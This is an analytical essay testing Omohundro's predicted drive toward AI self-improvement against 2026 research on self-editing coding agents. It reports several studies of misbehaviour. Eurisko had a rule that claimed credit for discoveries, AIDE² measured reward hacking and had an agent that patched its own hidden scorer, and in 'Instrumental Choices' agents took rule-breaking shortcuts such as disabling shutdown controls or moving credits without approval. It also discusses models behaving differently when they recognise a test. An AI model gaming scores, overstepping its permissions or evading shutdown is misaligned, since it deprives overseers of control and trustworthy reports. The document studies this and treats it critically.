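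The table compares Omohundro's account of self-improvement with how developers have actually improved AI.

| | Omohundro's picture in 2007 | AI development up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the improvement | The system, as a means to its goal | Companies and their researchers |
| What changes | The system's own code, its programming language and its hardware | Mostly the weights of a new model, through more chips, better data, new network designs and new training methods |
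| Who makes the change | The system itself | A training program that people set up, increasingly with existing models writing the code and running experiments |
| How they check it | Proofs that the new code is correct, plus estimates of its speed | Benchmarks, automated tests and human review |
| What limits it | The resources worth spending on it, and finally the laws of physics | Chips for experiments, good data, training time and human judgment |

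He was right that better AI would be useful for almost any purpose. Companies that want to sell software, find new drugs or keep ahead of competitors all have this reason to improve their models, so they invest in that first. He was also right that programs would write and optimise most code, though they learned to do so from vast amounts of text and test their work far more often than they prove it correct.

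His account is wrong about where the motive came from. People, not models, decided that the Transformer was better than the LSTM and that reinforcement learning deserved more compute. A model had no way to prefer its own improvement while a training program was adjusting its weights.

This counts only weakly against the drive. Omohundro's prediction was about systems that choose among many actions in the world, and until recently hardly any AI system did. The agents of 2026 do, but their work for Anthropic is still poor evidence of a drive, because when engineers ask Claude to speed up a training program, they are giving it that goal. Better evidence would be an agent with an unrelated task trying to improve itself because that would help with the task.

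Where people supply the motive for improving AI systems, they can also withdraw it, whereas Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop a capable system from improving itself. 机器之心 reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its weights from theft. The delay slows one company, but its competitors may still go ahead.

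## Programs that rewrite their own code

When Claude speeds up a training program at Anthropic, it edits another system's code. A smaller group of programs edit their own code, which brings them closer to the machine Omohundro described in a 2007 talk. The best-known early attempt began three decades before that talk.

### Eurisko

AM, a 1976 program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, made discoveries in elementary mathematics. It stored the definition of each concept as a few lines of code in the programming language Lisp, and formed new concepts by altering that code. For example, it could take the test for a set whose members are all sets, replace "set" with "list", and get the test for a list whose members are all lists. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, steered it toward promising changes. AM did well at first but then stopped producing useful concepts. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear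 to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, attributes this to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

Lenat designed a second program, Eurisko, to get past this limit. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so they could alter one another. One heuristic was for generalising anything that had been used many times, and Eurisko applied it to another heuristic. The original had counted as potentially relevant only if all its conditions held, but the new version needed just one of them. The new version was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One rule it kept was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

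Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles, worked out how the winning fleet differed from the losing one, and turned the differences into rules for the next design. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament fielded about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a different design.

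Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 82 to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

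Eurisko also wrote a heuristic that exploited the program's rating system. This heuristic, one of the first it wrote, quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat discovered that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could alter any ordinary safeguard he added, so he put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

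Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would also improve its main control program, but its edits "always resulted in bugs". He thought it did not understand programming well enough. He also compared a large program to a structure in unstable balance, which almost any random change will break. Eurisko's edits worked only on code that he had divided into small labelled pieces with known purposes. After he rewrote the heuristics this way, reducing their average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, Eurisko began to produce useful new heuristics.

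In 1983 Lenat thought the main obstacle was representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase drew a similar lesson from Eurisko and noted that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Lenat later argued that a program needed a very large store of everyday knowledge before it could start to learn in the usual ways, such as by reading. In late 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to build that store.

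Eurisko could represent and change much of its own code, which is more than Broersen's chess programs can do. It gained little from this because it was bad at writing code.

### Propose, test and keep

Language models are much better programmers because they have learned from human code which changes are likely to work. Since 2023, researchers have built self-improving agents around them, and most of these agents use the same loop. A language model reads the agent's scaffold and proposes a change, and the system runs the changed version on a set of tasks. If it scores well, the system keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

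Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write such an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold. The loop produces a series of scaffolds, Σ₀, Σ₁, Σ₂ and so on, while θ stays the same.

Testing a rewrite replaces the proof that the Gödel machine of 2003 would have required before making it, but a test can mislead by chance. Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of solving each of 60 tasks, and 20 different rewrites leave its ability unchanged. Their scores will typically differ from 60 per cent by about 6 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 72 per cent on average. A loop that kept the highest scorer would record a gain of about 12 points from a change that did nothing. Researchers reduce this problem by running each task several times, and they can detect it by testing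 the final agent on tasks not used in the selection.

Testing is also slow. Trying 100 versions on 60 tasks each takes 6,000 runs, and each may involve a long programming job.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It improves a coding agent, one that fixes bugs and adds features to software. The "Darwin" in its name refers to its archive, a growing collection of agents from which new ones descend. Each round has five steps:

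1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high benchmark scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and suggests a general improvement, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The parent carries out the suggestion on a copy of its own code, as it would any other programming job.
4. The system runs the changed copy on benchmark tasks and records its score.
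5. If the copy still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step lets the system return to an agent that at first looked like a failure. A plain hill-climbing loop cannot do this because it always builds on the current best agent.

The design assumes that writing a better coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that solves more benchmark problems should also be better at writing the next version. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark score as a proxy for this rewriting ability.

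Zhang and colleagues reported that the agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to about 31 per cent. The model's weights did not change, so all the gains came from changes to the scaffold.

Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine again in 2026 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent solved 60 per cent of them, and the agent that the machine produced solved 86.7 per cent, or 16 more tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later variant that judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, reached 88.3 per cent.

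Ren and colleagues compared these systems with their own, ELITE, which never runs its new versions on tasks while it is improving. The model proposes several changes and makes each one in a separate copy of the same parent. It then reads all the resulting code, decides which changes would work together, and writes a new version that combines them. The system accepts this version if automatic checks show that it still runs. The final agent solved 85.6 per cent of the tasks, less than one task behind the Darwin Gödel Machine on average, in about a ninth of the time. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks on the separate copies, performance collapsed.

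ELITE is the closest of these systems to what Omohundro had in mind, because the model judges a change by reading the code. But its judgment is an informed guess rather than a proof, and Ren and colleagues did not know the changes had helped until they tested the finished agent.

### What each system may change

Other systems use similar loops but differ in how much of themselves they can edit. STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023, starts with a short "improver", a program that prompts a language model for better versions of other programs and keeps the best. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code. Gödel Agent and SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) can rewrite all of their own code.

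Some later systems deliberately restrict what can be changed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, which changes only an agent's memory, including its stored skills, its method of tracking progress, and its rules for when to use a skill. A separate model finds the part of the memory that caused a failure and proposes a repair, which Recuris keeps only if it passes a fixed test on other tasks. On a benchmark of retail customer service, Recuris raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 72.4 to 87.9 per cent.

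| System | What it may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | The language model and the score |
| Gödel Agent, SICA | The agent's whole code | The language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | The language model, the benchmark and the rules of the archive |
| Recuris | The agent's memory | The language model, the model that proposes repairs and the acceptance test |
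| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve other problems | Its own search method |

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a similar loop for a different purpose. It keeps a population of candidate programs for a problem that people have chosen, uses a language model to vary them, and scores the results. Researchers have used it to speed up code for the graphics chips that AI runs on, among other things. AlphaEvolve improves these programs, but its search procedure stays largely as people designed it. Faster chip code may help people train a better model for a later version of AlphaEvolve, but AlphaEvolve does not make that change itself.

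Changing a model's weights takes further training rather than edits to code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that adjust a model while it is in use. Some change only a small add-on to the network, while others change all the weights. The model's own predictions may guide the change, for instance when it is trained to give the same answer to slightly different versions of a question. Adam Zweiger and colleagues (2025) let a model write the material for its own further training. In all these cases, a training program still carries out the update.

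An agent can also choose training data for another model. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents search for public data, train a small model on it, study the results and try again, for five rounds. The agents tried to improve the model in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance at the same time. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, raised scores on separate test questions by only 2.3 points on average. In one model, it raised the medical score by 14.8 points but lowered the mathematics score by 4.3. The agents were improving much smaller models, with three to seven billion weights, rather than themselves.

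### AIDE²

AIDE², which the company Weco AI published in September 2026, tries to improve research ability directly, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine used coding scores as a proxy. Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE² as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code and tests whether the new version does better research.

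The inner agent receives one set of scores as it works, but the outer loop selects agents by a second set, calculated on data the inner agent has no access to. An agent that only learned to raise its visible scores would therefore gain nothing. Because every version has the same budget, a better score on the second set has to come from a better method.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

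The main changes dealt with problems familiar to human engineers. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from one early draft. The final agent chooses among five general strategies, and at every fifth step it continues its best solution under a different strategy. The starting agent also reread its entire history whenever it wrote something new, while the final agent reads a short summary. On two benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

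Some changes had no effect. The final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on their test runs, it never changed a choice. They do not know how many other parts of the agent are useless leftovers.

They then tested the agents on four benchmarks they had not used for selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any in the loop. But a version from the middle of the run did better than the final agent on two of the four.

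Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task. They asked agents to write faster versions of small programs for graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers then used the programs in training complete neural networks to see how much of the speedup remained. The rate of reward hacking was 55 per cent for the starting agent, 39 per cent for the middle version, 32 per cent for the final agent and 39 per cent for the human-designed agent.

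This is encouraging, because nothing in the loop rewarded honesty on this kind of task. One possible cause is an instruction the loop added to every request for code, which reminded the model that hidden data would determine the score. But Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrite was responsible. They had only 38 test cases, so the fall from 55 to 32 per cent was a difference of nine cases, and the lead over the human-designed agent was three cases.

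Another accepted rewrite affected the scoring. In one task, a single failed test case crashed the script that calculated the hidden score, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues stress that the agent repaired the fault and did not exploit it. It is still awkward that a rewritten agent could influence how its hidden score was calculated. Lenat removed this kind of access after his rule began taking credit for other rules' discoveries.

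In the main run, the same human-designed agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every change to an agent running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next change but did none of the editing itself. Recursive self-improvement in the stricter sense would also require each version to be better than the last at making the next one.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this by letting the middle version do the rewriting. Over three runs of 50 proposals each, the agents it produced reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent did the rewriting. They called the result inconclusive because the runs varied too much to rank the two, and said more runs would have been too expensive.

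As with Claude's work on Anthropic's training code, people supplied the motive. They wrote the loop, chose the tasks and how to score them, and paid for the computing. The experiments therefore show what agents can do to their own code, but not whether they would keep doing it if they were free to stop.

### When the gains run out

Loops that repeatedly revise the same thing tend to make smaller and smaller gains. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, explain why with a simple inequality. Suppose the quality of an agent's work starts at V₀ and the best it could ever reach is B. If round t adds a gain of η_t, then

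η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.60 on a scale that ends at 1 can gain at most 0.40. At most 40 rounds can each add 0.01 or more, so the gains must shrink toward zero.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that B stays constant as long as the agent can reach only a fixed set of changes. A new tool may enlarge that set, which could let B rise even if the weights never change. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it to check repairs it could not check before. The researchers assume that frozen weights still impose some final ceiling, but an agent that keeps improving its scaffold might speed up for a while before reaching it.

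They used two kinds of data to look for levelling off in practice. On 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, they gave Claude models four attempts to fix each problem. The average gain from each additional round was as follows.

| Model | Second attempt | Third attempt | Fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The loop stopped working on a task once its solution passed, so the remaining tasks were fewer and harder each time. The shrinking gains therefore don't necessarily mean that the agents were approaching a ceiling.

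The other data came from 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell from one save to the next. But the same decline appeared in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools existed. People usually make the big changes first and polish afterwards, so the decline would appear even if the agents had no ceiling. In both this data set and the first, the agents were revising other software, not their own scaffolds.

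Using more agents did not help much either. Choosing the best answer from several agents can do no better than the best agent could eventually do on its own. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Most of the 30 agents that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested failed on the same 23 of the 55 tasks, probably because all 30 used models from one family.

Loops that revise agents or models give more direct evidence, though there is less of it. Wang and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent and small model, and in seven of them the highest score the agent could see came before the last round. AIDE² accepted two of its first six proposals and only five of the next 93. Its main run ended at a grade of 0.778, and later runs that started from its middle version finished at almost the same grade. This might be the limit of Gemini 3 Flash, the model inside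 every version, or the selection tasks might have little room left for improvement.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate these explanations, but they have not run it. It would give one fixed model four scaffolds in turn. The first has no tools, the second lets the model run tests, the third also lets it search code, and the fourth lets it write new tools and keep them. The model would attempt the same tasks with each scaffold for the same number of rounds, even after succeeding. If better scaffolds let it solve tasks that it could not solve before in any number of attempts, the ceiling depends on the scaffold as well as the weights.

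According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly call for new tests after events in training. An agent that rewrote its scaffold between two such events could become more capable without anyone testing it again.

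## Whether present AI models seek to improve themselves

The agents that edit their own scaffolds do so because people built a loop and told them to. Omohundro predicted that a capable system given some other job would improve itself without being told to, because that would help with the job.

Suppose a company asks an agent to answer customers' support tickets, and the agent's search tool is slow. Each ticket takes two minutes. Rewriting the tool would take 20 minutes and cut the time per ticket to one minute, so it would save time only if there were more than 20 tickets. For 10 tickets, the rewrite would increase the total time from 20 minutes to 30. For 200 tickets, it would reduce the total from 400 minutes to 220.

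An agent with Omohundro's drive would rewrite the tool if it had 200 tickets to handle, but not if it had 10. This behavior would be good evidence of the drive because nobody had mentioned the tool, the rewrite served another goal, it took time the agent could have spent on tickets, and the agent did it only when there were enough tickets to make up for that time. An agent that rewrote its tools before every job, even short ones, would merely have a habit of doing so.

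Much of what researchers call self-improvement lacks these features. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, defines it as a model repeatedly enhancing its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The loops that people set up around coding agents can fit that definition, regardless of what the agents would do if left alone. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) keeps Omohundro's meaning and cites recent work on language models as making such self-improvement more feasible. But a model that can improve itself may never try to.

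Models' statements that they want to change are even weaker evidence. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that in Anthropic's automated interviews, its Mythos model repeatedly complained that it had no say in its own training and deployment. A model can produce such a complaint because people have written a lot about how an AI might feel. Wanting a say in its training is also different from wanting to be better at its work, and models' reports about themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour.

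### When a model may rewrite its own instructions

The closest thing to an experiment on open-ended self-change is Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), which let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. The models' weights stayed fixed.

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model could draft a new one, hold test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopt or discard the draft. When it adopted one, it wrote a note to its successor, which started the process again. The model could end the run at any point by declaring that no further change would help. Otherwise Stroganov stopped it after 20 versions.

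In each run, he gave the model one of three instructions. In the "freedom" condition, he told the model that it had no assigned goal and could do what it liked with the tools. In the "happiness" condition, he asked it to make a happier version of itself. In the "improvement" condition, he asked it to make a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant. All three instructions said that stopping was acceptable. He ran each combination three times, for a total of 54 experiments and 3,727 test conversations. The table shows how many runs ended because the model chose to stop.

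| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

The two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, 14 of them within three versions. They threw away about 70 per cent of their drafts, and in several runs Opus generated text questioning whether it was improving things "or rearranging deck chairs". GPT-4o threw away fewer than 4 per cent. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to 101 versions, and it still had not stopped.

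The models that kept writing new versions changed them in different ways. GPT-4o's fiftieth version had the same eight sections as the one before, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering". GPT-4o described this as a significant improvement. Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called it a genuine step forward. Under the happiness instruction, Gemini 3 Pro wrote itself a series of characters, such as the Weaver and the Gardener, each of which criticized the last. After a few versions it would return to an earlier one.

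Stroganov then tested whether the changes made in the improvement condition helped. He took questions the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers under the old and new prompts. The same model, working under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. He counted a choice only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons gave a stable preference. GPT-5.1's new prompts won three comparisons and lost eight, with seven undecided. Opus's new prompts won seven of ten and lost one, mostly because of its first version. Across the five models tested, a first version beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

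None of the models seems to have considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations and found no case where a model questioned a result for that reason or repeated a test to check it.

His main conclusion is that the model mattered more than the instruction. That is fair for the Claude models, which always stopped and account for 18 of the 31 stops. But the instruction made a large difference for the other four models, which stopped in 9 of 12 runs when they had no goal, 3 of 12 when he asked them to become happier, and 1 of 12 when he asked them to become better. They went on changing themselves mainly when he had asked them to, which looks more like obedience than a drive.

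The freedom condition comes closest to unprompted behaviour. All 18 of its runs produced at least one new prompt, 134 in total, although no one had asked for any. But nearly all the tools were for writing and testing prompts, and the instructions listed changing the prompt as something a model might like to do. The models also had no task that a better prompt would help with, and rewriting the prompt again took nothing away from any other goal. So the experiment could not show models improving themselves as a means to something else.

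A system that improves itself to serve a goal should stop when the gains run out, as the chess program did after one course of study. The Claude models' early stopping is consistent with such a drive, but equally consistent with having no drive. GPT-4o's hundred rewrites with no detectable effect are harder to explain as the pursuit of any goal.

The samples are small. A model that stops half the time would stop in all three runs of a condition one time in eight, so a single cell of the table is weak evidence. Nine stops in nine runs are stronger evidence, but a model that stops 72 per cent of the time would still produce that result about one time in twenty. Grok-4's three improvement runs were cut off by a limit on text length at version 18 or 19, so nobody knows when they would have stopped. Stroganov adds that companies give their models hidden default instructions, which may explain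 part of the difference between models. He also discloses that Claude helped to write the paper.

### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the wider idea that models pursue instrumental goals, with more care about the models' motives. They gave ten models seven tasks in simulated office computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget was running out. The agent could cut usage and ask for an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

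The shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls and taking resources, which Omohundro's theory predicts for almost any goal. Each job had eight versions that differed in one respect at a time, and each model did every version three times, for 1,680 runs. After each run, a program checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account.

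Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The comparisons between versions, each of which had 210 runs, are more informative than the overall rate.

| Change to the job | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | 4 | 37 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 4 | 17 |
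| The rules are vague | 4 | 14 |
| The job is described as critical | 4 | 4 |
| The shortcut is permitted but no longer helps | 17 | 1 |

A claim about drives needs evidence like that in the last row. Agents had the same permission in both versions but used the shortcut far more often when it helped with the job. They ignored urgent language. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records indicated a deliberate shortcut, agents had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw no sign of coherent planning against users, and warn that behaviour alone does not establish why a model acted as it did.

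None of the seven tasks measures self-improvement, though two come near it. In one, the agent has to submit a training job to run on graphics chips and can get more capacity by using an account that isn't its own, but the model it would train belongs to the user. In the other, an agent answering support tickets can leave hidden notes for later sessions, which would give those sessions a better memory, a modest form of self-improvement. But these two tasks and two others together produced only 13 of the 86 shortcuts, in 960 runs.

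The jobs were also short, so an improvement had little time to be useful, and the researchers list the lack of long-running memory as a limitation.

### What training does to these tendencies

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching goals, so it might be expected to increase instrumental behaviour if that behaviour comes from pursuing goals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* using OLMo 3, whose developers have released copies saved at many points during training. They gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 successive copies of the version with seven billion weights. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning, such as evading shutdown or deceiving people.

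| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Finished model | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger version with 32 billion weights, for which the researchers tested only two copies, it fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. They suggest that the type of reinforcement learning matters. A program checked the model's answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and seeking resources or avoiding shutdown does little to help a model solve an equation. The same would apply to self-improvement, because a task that ends after one answer has no later work that would benefit.

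There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Across the 76 scenarios, the smaller model's instrumental responses fell from 19 to 9. The abstract and the main text give different significance values for this fall, though all are below 5 per cent. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of responses at the peak, little better than chance, and on 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 word fragments. If the finished model reasons at greater length, the judges may have seen more unfinished answers from it.

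The study also examines what models write. Its six categories include making copies of oneself and hacking computer systems, but none covers a model improving its own performance at a task. It shows that training can increase or decrease a model's instrumental reasoning, so a measurement on one finished model is weak evidence about models in general.

### What developers report

In the September 2026 system card (a report on testing and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A model with no tendency to improve itself could still cause such incidents, so the rating is weak evidence about whether these models seek to improve themselves.

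*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews what is new in the card for Mythos 5.2, under headings that include cheating during training, escapes from test environments and "goal-guarding", which means protecting one's present goals from change. These topics are closer to the predicted drive, but none of the headings concerns a model trying to improve itself. Omohundro predicted goal-guarding separately, and it can even work against self-improvement.

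OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a later clarification that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Similarly, if nobody has given an agent a chance to improve itself in a way that would harm its work, the absence of such behavior in other tests is no evidence for or against a drive to improve itself.

### Explanations for the weak results

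One possible explanation is that the tests are too short or give the models no goal that an improvement would serve. This seems right but incomplete. Even an ideal reasoner would ignore its slow tool in a job of 10 tickets, according to the support-ticket figures, and Stroganov's models were given no job.

Another possible explanation is that the available improvements were too small. No model in these studies could change its weights, and a self-written prompt was barely better than none. But the self-editing agents have shown that changes to the scaffold can bring large gains in long programming jobs, so an agent with enough work ahead of it could gain from improving its scaffold even with fixed weights.

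Training may also hold the tendency back. Companies train models to do what users ask and not to overstep, which may be the kind of explicit counteraction that Omohundro allowed for. The effect of permission in *Instrumental Choices* suggests that rules suppress instrumental behaviour to some extent. But this explanation could account for any negative result, so it is useful only if researchers find the tendency in models without such training, or see it emerge once a model has permission.

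A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, a judge found signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema objects that the company does not report how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model might hold back, or it might act out the self-improving AI it has read about. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

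Finally, the premise may be false for present models. An agent built on a language model may take the next sensible step in its task, as the people whose work it learned from would, rather than compare whole futures as Omohundro's chess machine does. The shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* show that such agents respond to how useful an action is, but those shortcuts were available at once and solved the immediate problem. Spending 20 minutes now to save three hours later requires more planning.

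The support-ticket job could help to separate these explanations if researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The jobs are too short | Vary the number of tickets from 5 to 2,000 | Agents start rewriting the tool somewhere above 20 tickets |
| The gains are too small | Offer further training that works in some runs and does nothing in others | Agents give up time for the training that works and skip the other |
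| Training holds the tendency back | Permit changes to the tool, and test copies saved earlier in training | More rewriting with permission, or by the earlier copies |
| The model recognises a test | Weaken the internal signals that accompany this recognition | The rate of rewriting changes |
| The premise is false | Combine long jobs, large gains and permission | Agents leave the tool alone, though they can work out when asked that a rewrite would pay |

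The last row needs the extra question because an agent that can't estimate the benefit may have the drive but lack the judgment to act on it.

Such an experiment would need many more runs than Stroganov's three per condition. If agents rewrote the tool in 5 per cent of long jobs, about the rate at which they took shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none of 20 runs included a rewrite. About 60 runs per condition would be needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.
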